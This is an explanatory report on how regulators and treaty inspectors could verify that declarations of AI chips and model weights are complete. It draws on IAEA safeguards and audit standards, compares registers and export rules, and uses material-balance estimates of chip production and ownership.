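# Verifying that voluntary declarations and surrenders of AI chips and model weights are complete

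## What a complete declaration is, and why it is hard to verify

Completeness verification means checking that a declaration leaves nothing out. In AI, such declarations would cover chips and model weights. AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, are processors built to train or run AI models, and large developers use them by the thousand. Model weights are the numbers that a model has learned in training, and anyone with a file of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Whether a government wants a register of chips or weights to enforce a limit on training, or wants holders to surrender some of them, it starts from a list that the holders wrote.

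Suppose a firm declares 10,000 chips. An inspector visits its data center, reads every serial number and finds all 10,000, each in the rack where the declaration puts it. The list is correct, but the firm may still have another 2,000 chips in a rented hall in a different city. Inspecting the same data center again, more carefully, would not reveal them.

### Correctness and completeness

The terms "correct" and "complete" come from nuclear safeguards, the inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. A declaration is correct if everything on it exists and is as described, and complete if it lists everything it should. Under the comprehensive safeguards agreements that most countries have signed, the IAEA has the right and the obligation to verify both (IAEA 2013). Correctness supports the claim that nobody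 has diverted declared material, and completeness supports the claim that there are no undeclared activities.

Whether a declaration is complete depends on the rule that sets what must be declared. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022), for example, defines undeclared material as material that a country has not declared although its agreement obliges it to. If a register covers only sites with more than 1,000 chips, a firm with one site of 900 can leave them all out and the register is still complete. The undeclared remainder, meaning the chips or weights within a scheme's scope that are missing from its declarations, can therefore shrink or grow when somebody changes the scope, even if no chips move.

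Until the early 1990s the IAEA was good at checking that a country's declaration was correct but had little means of testing whether it was complete. Richard Hooper, who managed the reform that followed, writes in an article for the IAEA (2003) that inspectors used to verify a country's first report location by location, tacitly assuming it was complete. Then Iraq turned out to have a secret weapons program. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the system centered on declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

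The reform had the agency evaluate the country as a whole rather than individual facilities. Hooper lists what the agency has to establish before it will call a declaration complete. The declared program must be internally consistent. Overall production, imports and inventories of nuclear material must match the use that the program implies, and purchases of specialized equipment must also fit the program. Analysts must identify and evaluate every plausible route by which the country could get weapons-usable material, and resolve every significant inconsistency. Much of this work is looking for conflicts between the declaration and what the agency knows from other sources, rather than searching directly for a hidden plant. For chips, a comparable inconsistency would be a firm's electricity use, purchases or published models being too large for the hardware it has declared.

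Checking that a declaration is complete is slow. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 countries and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. It concluded that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use in 75 of those countries. For another 61, which had accepted the same wider inspection rights, it could conclude this only for declared material, because it was still evaluating whether anything undeclared existed. An EU statement to the agency's board in 2026 put the numbers at 75 and 63. Nuclear inspectors also have an advantage that chip inspectors would lack, since they can take environmental samples and analyze them for traces of nuclear material.

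### The two directions of an audit

Accountants have long had the same problem with company assets, and their explanation is probably the clearest. A teaching article from ACCA, a professional body for accountants, uses the example of a company's equipment register. Picking entries from the register and looking for the machines tests whether the listed equipment exists, while picking machines on the factory floor and looking for them in the register tests whether the register is complete. Auditors attending a stock count do both. Under the FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 501 Audit evidence*, an older British and Irish standard, they can trace items from the records to the stock and from the stock to the records.

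Even in the second direction, walking the floor of the declared data center and checking each chip against the list would expose an unlisted chip in that building but not the rented hall. According to PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, an auditor cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones, and has to select from a source in which the omitted items would appear. To find unrecorded debts, for example, the auditor looks at the payments the company made afterwards. To find unrecorded sales, the auditor starts from shipping documents.

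If a test starts from the declaration, a larger sample will not help it find undeclared items. The PCAOB standard treats this as a risk separate from sampling error, because an auditor who examines every recorded item can still miss unrecorded ones. In the chip example, inspectors have no chance of finding a chip in the rented hall, whether they check 500 declared chips or all 10,000.

The inspector needs evidence that the firm did not write, such as a manufacturer's delivery records, customs entries, or readings from the power company's meters. Some of the most useful evidence concerns something other than the asset itself. In ACCA's article, the auditor reads through the repairs and maintenance account, which sometimes includes spending on equipment that was never entered in the asset register. Similarly, if a firm pays for cooling at an address where it has declared no chips, that would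 raise the question of whether it has undeclared chips there. But if the firm chose which invoices to show, they may have the same omissions as the declaration.

### Chips and weights as things to count

Counting chips is a crude measure because they differ greatly in capacity. The usual remedy is to convert them into H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. A firm with 5,000 H100s and 5,000 older chips of a third the capacity has 10,000 chips but about 6,700 H100-equivalents. The conversion depends on which features are compared, since two chips that do arithmetic at the same speed can differ in memory, making one better at some jobs.

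The work that chips do has its own unit, the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step. The total measures the size of a training run, and FLOP per second measures the speed of the hardware. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the most powerful systems of 2024 at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP of training. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the precision common in training. Ten thousand of them, running at 40% of that speed for 30 days (2,592,000 seconds), do:

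10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP

The firm's declared chips could match a leading 2024 training run in a month, and the 2,000 chips in the rented hall could do so in five. How large an undeclared remainder a scheme can tolerate depends on calculations like this and on what the scheme is meant to prevent.

Chips have several properties that help a verifier. A few factories, most of them owned by the Taiwanese company TSMC, make nearly all advanced chips. Each chip can be in only one place, and its maker can give it a serial number. Chips also use a lot of power. At about 700 watts each, 10,000 H100s draw about 7 megawatts, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers. Most importantly, chips can't be copied. If a factory shipped 10,000 and a register accounts for 9,000, the other 1,000 must be somewhere, possibly in a scrapyard.

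Model weights are harder to account for than chips. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, makes a two-terabyte file, which fits on a portable drive. Copying the file uses up nothing and leaves the original unchanged. A computer may log the copying, but the log belongs to the holder. There is also no factory output to check the declared total against, because anyone who has the weights can make more copies. A missing copy matters far more than one missing chip out of 10,000, because it contains the whole model.

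Running a large model takes hardware, so a hidden copy of its weights is of limited use to somebody without chips to run it on. A fairly complete account of chips therefore gives some evidence about who could use undeclared weights, though not about who has them.

### Registration and surrender

Registering chips or weights means telling an authority what one holds while keeping it. Surrendering them means handing them over, destroying them or placing them in monitored custody. An omission matters more under surrender. Suppose a country has 100,000 chips, of which 2,000 are undeclared. Under registration, the hidden chips are 2% of the country's computing capacity and give their owner no great advantage over anyone else. If the other 98,000 then go into custody, the hidden 2,000 are the only chips anyone in the country can use freely. Surrender therefore requires a more complete declaration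 than registration does, and it gives holders more reason to hide some of what they have.

Before surrendered chips are destroyed, inspectors need to have evidence of which chips existed, because they can't recount destroyed chips later as they can registered ones. Surrendering model weights shows only that the holder had the copy it delivered.

### Two meanings of "voluntary"

A scheme can be voluntary because holders are free not to join it, or because no law compels the declarations themselves. Nuclear safeguards include both kinds. Countries decide whether to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but a member without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, and an omission is a breach. The treaty's five nuclear-weapon states each offer a list of eligible facilities, and the IAEA chooses which of them to inspect. These states have also told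 the agency that they will voluntarily report certain exports of nuclear material.

For the five states, the agency's statement for 2024 therefore covers only nuclear material in the selected facilities. However many inspections it carried out under those terms, the agency could not determine whether the list of facilities was complete, and the agreements do not require it to. A voluntary register in which AI companies nominate their own data centers for inspection would have the same limitation.

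Another difficulty is that firms can choose not to join, and those that join may differ from those that don't. Suppose a country's companies hold 100,000 chips. Firms with 70,000 of them join a register, and thorough checks find that they left out 700, so the declarations of the firms that joined are 99% complete. The other 30,000 chips belong to firms that never joined, so if the register is meant to describe the whole country, 30,700 chips are undeclared.

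The verifier also cannot use the 1% to predict how honest those other firms would have been. Some may have stayed out because they have something to hide, and others because they dislike the paperwork or fear for their trade secrets. Even the innocent reasons make the extrapolation unreliable, because they too may distinguish the firms that stayed out from the members. Hooper notes that in the equivalent case, where a country has not accepted the wider inspection rights of an additional protocol, the IAEA draws no formal conclusion about completeness, however well things look elsewhere.

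### Putting a limit on what nobody has shown

Nobody can observe that something is absent from an entire country. For AI, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the problem into workable tasks. It focuses on the use of thousands of chips for months at a time. To show that no such use is undeclared, a verifier must account for the use of every known data center, then show that no actor has hidden data centers, or large scattered collections of chips, sufficient for a violation. An inventory helps mainly with the second task, because even a register of every chip in the world could leave the use of some chips unknown.

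The practical approach is to use independent evidence to set an upper limit on how much is undeclared. Suppose the manufacturer gives the inspector 300 serial numbers, drawn at random from the chips it delivered to the firm, and all 300 appear on the firm's declaration. If a share *p* of the firm's chips were undeclared, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is just under 5% at *p* = 1%. The inspector can therefore be 95% confident that less than 1% of the firm's chips are undeclared, which for a declaration of 10,000 means no more than about 100 chips. If the inspector had checked only 30 serial numbers and found them all declared, the limit would be about 1,050 chips.

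An honest finding on completeness generally takes this form, with a limit on how much could be undeclared and a level of confidence in that limit. Its weakest part is usually the assumption that the 300 serial numbers are a random sample of everything the firm holds, including whatever it is hiding. If the 2,000 chips in the rented hall came through a reseller under another company's name, they were never on the manufacturer's list. The calculation would still give a limit of 100, which would be too low by a factor of 20. Sampling more serial numbers from the same list would make the limit look more precise without correcting it.

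The better response is to look for a different kind of evidence. Wasil and colleagues review satellite and infrared images, energy monitoring, customs data, financial records and whistleblowers, and describe how a determined party could evade each one. They argue for combining methods so that the strengths of one cover the weaknesses of another. For example, a data hall whose purchase records name the wrong company still uses electricity, which energy monitoring could detect, and still needs staff, who could report it. The IAEA, which has been doing verification for far longer, says in its glossary that it aims for credible assurance, and that absolute assurance is not possible.

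## What existing and proposed registers require holders to declare

None of the laws described here requires a company to list every AI chip or every copy of model weights it holds. Some apply to large AI models, some to the computing capacity data centers rent out, and some to transfers of chips. The schemes closest to a full register are only proposals. The most detailed is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains its text.

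Nearly all of these schemes are or would be compulsory for the companies they cover, but each company still writes its own list. Making declaration compulsory increases the penalty for a company caught leaving something out, but does little to help inspectors find the omission.

### Registers of large models

Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. The Commission publishes a list of these models and can add an unreported model if it learns of one.

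The duty applies to companies that put models on the European market, so the Commission's list can be complete without including a model that a developer elsewhere trains and keeps for its own use. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that the Commission can also update the FLOP threshold without full parliamentary approval, so the duty could quickly expand to cover models that were previously outside it.

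New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires large developers to register with the state. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The register lists companies, so a complete register would identify the large developers but not show how many chips they own or where their weights are stored.

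In September 2024, the US Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, proposed a broader rule, under which developers and cloud providers would report large clusters of chips as well as large models. In *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), BIS described the reporting as mandatory and said it had already run a pilot survey. According to a summary by the law firm Akin, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), companies would have reported every quarter on their plans for the next six months. The thresholds were 10²⁶ operations for a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster, counting only clusters with networking of 300 gigabits per second or faster. BIS would then have sent questions, including some about how companies protected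 their model weights. Companies would have had 30 days to answer these and 7 days to answer any follow-up.

An H100 does 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, so the cluster threshold comes to about 101,000 H100s. A company with one cluster of 90,000 H100s, or even five separate clusters of that size, would have had no cluster to report. At 40% of full speed, 90,000 H100s reach the model threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 33 days, so a company that used them for one training run of that length would still have had to report the model. A company that used them only to run existing models for customers would have reported nothing.

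The proposal was based on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on January 20, 2025, before BIS had finalized the rule.

### Computing capacity for rent

BIS published an interim export rule on November 19, 2026. US rules already stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced American chips, but many companies believed that renting the same chips in a third country was lawful. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a license if it knows its chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in Macau or in any country on a US list that includes China, Russia and Iran. The rule also rescinds an earlier control on exporting model weights.

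TPP, or total processing performance, is the measure of chip capacity in US export rules. It multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles:

H100: 989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

Halving the bit length roughly doubles a chip's speed, so multiplying by the bit length stops a chip from scoring higher merely because it works with shorter numbers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced and has rescinded, would have let a buyer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). That is about 1,700 H100s.

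The 12 million TPP threshold counts only the computing capacity provided to restricted companies, not the data center's total capacity. A site with 50,000 H100s that rents 700 of them to a Chinese company is under the threshold, while a site with 800 that rents them all to the same company is over it. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) refers to capacity provided to "a company" in a restricted country, while WilmerHale writes of "companies". If the count runs separately for each company, ten unrelated Chinese firms could each rent 500 H100s at one site, 5,000 in total, and no license would be needed.

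#### Counting linked sites together

The BIS rule adds together the computing power of linked sites to determine whether a license is required. For example, suppose an operator rents one Chinese company 600 H100s in each of four cities. Each site provides 600 × 15,824 ≈ 9.5 million TPP, which is below the license threshold. If the sites are linked, their total is 38 million TPP, more than three times the threshold. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that sites are linked if their networks let them operate as a single pool of computing power. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data as signs of this.

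If the four sites shared nothing, they would count separately, even with the same owner and the same customer. An inspector applying the rule therefore has to know how the sites' networks are set up as well as how many chips they contain. Delivery records and satellite images don't show the network setup. The operator's network records probably do, but an operator that wants to stay under the threshold has a reason to describe its sites as separate.

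A simpler rule would add up everything a customer rents from an operator, whether or not the chips are linked. But it would cover a good deal of harmless capacity, because scattered chips have been much less useful than pooled ones for training a large model. This objection may be getting weaker. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research in which large-scale training worked with about a hundredth of the bandwidth between chips that it used to need.

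#### Checking the customer

The supplier is responsible for most of the checking and must find out how the foreign data center vets its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Missing information can therefore stop the sale, whereas in most registers it helps whoever left it out.

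The rule also applies if a customer in, say, Singapore trains models for a Chinese company, so vetting the direct customer is not enough. Checks also have to be repeated, because a data center that starts renting above the threshold two years after installing the chips needs authorization at that point, even if it had no part in importing them. Data centers that were already above the threshold have 90 days from November 19, or until about the middle of February 2027, to get a license. Computing power used exclusively for systems that recommend products or content, such as a retailer's, is excluded if the supplier files a report with BIS.

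These checks depend on what the data center's customers say about themselves, and a customer with something to hide may name a different owner. The rule's legal basis is also in some doubt. WilmerHale notes that BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity was outside its rules, and that BIS supported a bill to give it authority over such sales, which has not become law. If a court found that BIS had exceeded its authority, operators might be free to decide what to disclose about their rentals.

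### Records that follow the chips

The November rule comes closer to a register of chips, though only for some buyers. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. (The United Arab Emirates has separate terms.) Suppliers can skip the license if the recipient or its ultimate parent is based in the United States and they file monthly reports. The exporter must file these reports, according to WilmerHale and Katten's fuller explanation, although Katten also says at one point that recipients must report.

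Each report names the parties and their parent companies, the destination and any further end users, the product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date. The reports are useful for checking completeness because the holder of the chips did not write them. But the required contents listed by National Law Review don't include serial numbers, so an inspector could use the reports to compare total deliveries with a company's inventory, but not to match a particular chip to a particular sale.

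Malaysia plans to collect its information from data centers. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said in November 2026 that they would have to disclose how much electricity they use and how many GPUs (the most common type of AI chip) they import. He later clarified that they would have to declare only GPUs under US export controls (The Straits Times, *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*, 2026). Johari said the requirements would become law. His ministry does not yet have details of the data center operators' customers in China. Separately, Malaysia's Digital Ministry is drafting a data center bill that it expects to put before Parliament in 2027.

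Asking for electricity use as well as chip numbers is sensible because the two should roughly agree, but limiting the declaration to controlled GPUs makes the comparison much less useful. If a data center declares 5,000 controlled chips at 700 watts each, they account for 3.5 megawatts. If its meter reads 8 megawatts, the other 4.5 could be going to cooling, ordinary servers, GPUs it has no duty to declare, or controlled chips it has hidden. The ministry would need a count of the uncontrolled GPUs to narrow this down.

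The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would add evidence from the chips themselves by requiring exported chips to carry a mechanism for verifying their location. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted. The bill had not become law by March 2026, when SIA (2026), the American semiconductor industry's association, opposed it, arguing that the mechanisms were untested and might not be feasible. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

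#### Registers that begin at the factory

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose two linked registers. The first would require chip factories and suppliers to report their production volumes, specifications and sales to an international body. The second would track each high-performance chip after it leaves the factory, using a unique cryptographic identifier and a central database that records the chip's owners, location, declared purpose and every transfer. Certified auditors would visit the data centers that hold the chips, and inspectors would compare the manufacturers' entries with factory logs, customs documents and buyers' purchase data.

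Because the register records each chip individually, there is no minimum holding, and even a company with ten chips has to register them. The inspector can also check the owners' entries against the total in the factory records. Chips made before the register starts are an obvious gap because they never had a first entry. Owners would have to report those chips themselves, and there would be no factory records to check their reports against.

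Convergence Analysis, a research group, examined a possible US chip register before the 2024 election. It would combine registration by manufacturers with reports of later transfers. Manufacturer registration looks easy to enforce, because Nvidia and AMD had over 95% of the market for high-end chips, and the government would mostly deal with two or three companies. Transfer reporting would be harder to enforce. There was no US precedent for making one foreign organization report a sale to another, and Convergence Analysis expected American allies to object. BIS was also short of money. Most of the other chip designers keep their chips and sell access to them over the internet, so those chips might never be transferred, and a register that relied on transfer reports would have no record of them.

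### The MIRI draft treaty

The MIRI treaty would require governments, rather than companies, to make the declaration. Governments would choose whether to join, under pressure that could include sanctions, but chip owners in member countries would have to comply. Scher and colleagues considered letting owners submit chips voluntarily, which would be easier politically, but rejected the idea. They argue that some owners would refuse and that the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

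The unit is a "covered chip cluster", which the draft defines as a set of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same set if they are in the same place, are connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work on tasks together. Three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building would be enough. So would 54 of Nvidia's older RTX 3090 gaming cards. They have at most half the computing capacity of 16 H100s, but their combined memory, at 24 gigabytes each, exceeds the limit of 1,280 gigabytes.

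Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 16 H100s based on how long a cluster that size would take to reach the treaty's training limits. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²² FLOP. At 8-bit precision and half of full speed, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. They cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would exceed the threshold by accident.

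Within 120 days of the treaty entering into force, each government must find every covered cluster in its territory, make an inventory and bring the chips into facilities that it has declared to a new international technical body. By the same deadline, it must submit a register of the chips' location, type and quantity, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. It must then update the register at least every 90 days. Before moving any AI chips, it must give at least 14 days' notice and get the technical body's approval, and inspectors can watch the move.

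Broken and surplus chips count as working chips on the register until the technical body certifies their destruction, so a government can't explain missing chips simply by claiming that it scrapped them. Monitors track new chips from fabrication until they are installed in a declared facility. A factory must stop making AI chips if monitors can't track its output.

The scheme is a partial surrender, because owners keep legal title but lose control over where the chips are kept and how they are used. A large data center could stay where it is, with inspectors on site. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into somebody else's building and use them remotely. Inspectors would monitor how the chips were used, and any whose use they could not verify would have to be switched off.

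A deadline of 120 days is short, partly because countries may need to build new space for the chips. Scher and colleagues suggest staggered deadlines as a possible alternative. Data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would comply in the first 10 days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones later. This would match the order in which inspectors could find them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would also give a government that wanted to cheat several extra weeks to hide its smaller clusters.

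Governments count the chips, so omissions can arise in two ways. An owner might hide chips from its government, which could use sales records, interviews with technicians and the police to find them. Or the government might know about the chips and leave them out, and its own search would then be very weak evidence that the declaration is complete. To detect this second kind of omission, the treaty relies on foreign intelligence and on challenge inspections, which other member countries can request at undeclared sites.

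### Gaps in scope and breaches

Leaving an item out of a declaration is a breach if the rule required the holder to declare it; otherwise, it is a gap in the rule's scope. Inspectors can find most gaps by reading the rule, but they need evidence from outside the declaration to find a breach. People sometimes interpret the same rule differently, and so disagree about whether undeclared chips are a breach or a gap.

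National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the business of renting chips abroad grew in Southeast Asia because it appeared to be outside the export rules. BIS now maintains that a control from October 2023 already covered part of this business, including cases where a restricted company used more than half of a data center's computing power. On BIS's reading, a Chinese company that rented 1,200 of the 2,000 H100s at a site was in breach even before the new rule. Renting 800 was not covered until November 2026 but now requires a license, since 800 H100s come to 12.7 million TPP, while renting 700 is still not covered. BIS encourages companies that broke the older rule to disclose this voluntarily.

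Small clusters are the most common gap. Under MIRI's draft treaty, a thousand offices could each lawfully keep 15 H100s, leaving 15,000 unregistered. The draft does prohibit splitting a larger cluster to get under the limit, or rotating chips between sites to avoid monitoring. An inspector who found a cluster of 15 would therefore need to know its history to tell whether it had always been that size, which is lawful, or had been split from a cluster of 30, which is a breach.

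Rules based on US export controls mostly don't cover older chips and consumer GPUs. Nvidia's V100, a data center chip from 2017, scores 2,000 TPP, well under the main control's threshold of 4,800. About eight V100s match one H100, so they matter only in large numbers, but a Malaysian declaration would omit a data center full of them even if its owner were honest. The MIRI definition avoids this gap by adding up the capacity of all the chips in the data center.

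In a colocation data center, the operator provides the building, power and cooling, and tenants bring their own servers. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times said that such operators may have little idea who ultimately uses the computing power, and that confidentiality agreements bind most data center operators. If the law requires only the operator to declare, the operator may be unable to list chips that it does not own and has no right to inspect. The BIS rule avoids this problem by applying to anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, which would include the tenant.

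Gaps in a register's rules can easily leave out more computing capacity than owners hide by breaking them. Suppose a country has AI chips equivalent to 100,000 H100s, with 15,000 in clusters too small to declare and 5,000 in older models that the rules ignore. Owners declare 78,000 of the remaining 80,000 and hide 2,000. A verifier could truthfully report that the register was 97.5% complete, even though it omitted 22% of the country's computing capacity.

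The table compares the schemes as they stood in late 2026.

| Scheme and status | Unit and threshold | Who declares | Who checks | Voluntary? | Outside by design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Developers | European Commission | No | Models kept off the European market; all chips |
| New York RAISE Act, effective January 2027 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with revenue above $500 million | Developers | State office | No | Smaller developers; all chips |
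| US 2024 proposal, not final when its executive order ended | Models above 10²⁶ operations; clusters of 10²⁰ operations per second or more | Developers and cloud providers | BIS, by written questions | No | Clusters below about 101,000 H100s |
| US 2026 rule, licenses | More than 12 million TPP provided to restricted companies across linked sites | Suppliers and data centers, when applying for a license | BIS; suppliers check customers | No | Capacity for other customers; unlinked sites below the threshold; recommender systems |
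| US 2026 rule, monthly reports | Shipments of advanced chips to US-based companies in five countries | Suppliers | BIS | A condition of skipping the license | Other countries; chips already delivered |
| Malaysian disclosure, planned | Imported GPUs under US export controls, and electricity use | Data centers | Government | No | Uncontrolled GPUs |
| Chip Security Act, a bill in March 2026 | Location of exported chips | Exporters | BIS | No | Chips that stay in the US; chips already exported |
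| Ownership register, proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues | Each high-performance chip, level not set | Manufacturers, then owners | International body and auditors | No | Lower-performance chips; chips made before it starts |
| MIRI draft treaty, proposed by Scher and colleagues | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Governments | International body and other member countries | For governments only | Smaller, unlinked clusters; countries that don't join |

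## Estimating how many chips exist and how many are missing from the register

Because chips can't be copied, an inspector can compare a register with the number of chips that factories have made. Inspectors call this comparison a material balance, a term from nuclear accounting. It takes the chips a holder had at the start of a period, adds those it made or bought, subtracts those it sold, scrapped or lost to failure, and compares the result with what the holder declares:

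gap = opening stock + made or bought − sold − scrapped or failed − declared

Suppose a firm had 40,000 chips in January, bought 15,000 during the year, sold 3,000 and scrapped 1,000. It should have 51,000 in December. If it declares 49,500, the gap is 1,500 chips. The firm may be hiding them, but they may also be in transit, or they may never have existed because a clerk entered a purchase invoice twice.

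For the world as a whole, sales between holders cancel out, because every chip that leaves one holder's stock joins another's. The world balance is therefore all chips ever made, minus dead chips, the makers' unsold stock and the chips on the register. A balance above zero would show that chips were missing but not who had them.

Each chip model needs its own balance. The H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China under US export rules, has only about 15% of an H100's computing capacity, based on figures in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. If an inspector counted all models together, 1,000 surplus H20s would offset 1,000 missing H100s, and the balance would show no shortfall.

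### The records behind each term

Most public figures on chip production come from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI. It works from company accounts, press reports and analysts' estimates. An inspector with a legal right to see the manufacturers' books should produce considerably more accurate figures, so Epoch AI's errors indicate how accurate estimates can be without that access.

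#### Factories, packaging and memory

The chip manufacturer TSMC publishes its quarterly revenue from each generation of silicon wafers. Epoch AI divides that revenue by an estimated price per wafer, about $20,000 for the 3-nanometer generation, to get the number of wafers. For the four quarters of 2025, its estimates were 4% to 13% higher than those of the research firm SemiAnalysis. Estimating the number of AI chips from the number of wafers requires further guesses about how many chips fit on a wafer, how many of them work, and how much of the output went into phones and other products.

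The next stage is packaging, in which TSMC joins the processor to its memory. Almost all high-end AI chips go through TSMC's CoWoS packaging process, so its capacity limits how many can be made. TSMC doesn't publish this capacity, but analysts estimate that it was 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, nearly double the figure a year earlier. Epoch AI interpolates linearly between the year-end figures to estimate capacity in each month.

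The memory comes from only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. They don't consistently report sales of this type of memory separately, and Epoch AI has more confidence in its annual totals (about $35 billion for 2025) than in its quarterly figures. Memory records are still a valuable check on a chip designer's declaration, because other companies keep them. A designer that understated its output would have bought more memory than its declared chips could hold.

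These records also count chips before they are sold. Epoch AI assumes that the processor leaves the factory about 10 weeks before the finished chip is sold, and that packaging starts about 8 weeks before the sale. At any time, then, factories have made many chips that buyers have not yet received. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, including raw materials and half-finished products. According to a Reuters report that Epoch AI cites, Nvidia had roughly 700,000 finished H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably awaiting permission for sale in China. An H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so an inspector who forgot to subtract that stockpile would find a false gap of about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

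#### Sales

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing every quarter but doesn't regularly say how many chips of each model it sold. Epoch AI estimates these numbers by splitting the revenue between models, based on Nvidia executives' comments to investors, and dividing by estimated prices. It estimates that Nvidia sold 4.3 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 2.54 million of the newer Blackwell generation outside China up to October 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the figures as 4 million and 3 million.

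The two totals, 6.84 million and 7 million chips, differ by only about 2%. The gap in capacity is larger because Nvidia's total includes more Blackwell chips, each with about 2.5 times the capacity of a Hopper. In H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's counts come to about 10.7 million and Nvidia's to 11.5 million, a difference of 7%, or more than 800,000. Huang's figures are round numbers, which may account for some of the difference.

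Nvidia is the best-documented company. Epoch AI cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million in March 2026, after switching to figures Amazon had disclosed. Most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span roughly a factor of two.

#### Customs

A verifier can use customs records to find out which country a chip went to. Epoch AI's *AI chips* summarizes estimates that Epoch AI published in October 2026, based on customs records and domestic production. By these estimates, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

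The international product codes that customs officers use can't separate AI chips from ordinary chips and PCs, according to World Trade Atlas, a website on trade data. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) finds that the United States reported only $40 billion of chip imports in 2023, and that these imports plus domestic production could account for only half of the chips the country consumed. Many of the others probably arrived inside finished equipment, which customs officers record under a different heading. The UN data also treat Hong Kong and mainland China as separate customs territories, so an analyst who added up exports could count a chip twice if it reached the mainland through Hong Kong.

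#### Scrapped and failed chips

Nobody outside the data centers has good figures on how many chips have failed. Epoch AI doesn't explicitly subtract retired chips from its totals. It argues that this makes little difference because chips generally last several years and sales have grown so fast that most chips are recent.

Scrap matters more in the balance of a single firm, because the firm writes the scrap log. Suppose a firm has 100,000 chips and reports that 5% failed during the year, when only 3% did. The balance would still add up, even though it omitted 2,000 working chips. An inspector would need to see the failed chips, or at least the serial numbers of those returned to the manufacturer.

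### The world total and its owners

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use Epoch AI's data to estimate how many chips could be outside a system of controls. They give a world total of 20.2 million "chips", of which 15.7 million have a known owner. By their count, Chinese owners have 1.12 million of the rest. The last 3.36 million belong partly to smaller companies that can be named and partly to owners nobody has identified.

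The unit is H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates from each chip model's speed in 8-bit arithmetic. ChinaTalk's figures for China's legal imports and Huawei chips add up to about 1.16 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.12 million above, but they represent about 3.2 million physical chips. An inspector who expected 1.12 million serial numbers from China would stop looking with about two-thirds of the chips uncounted.

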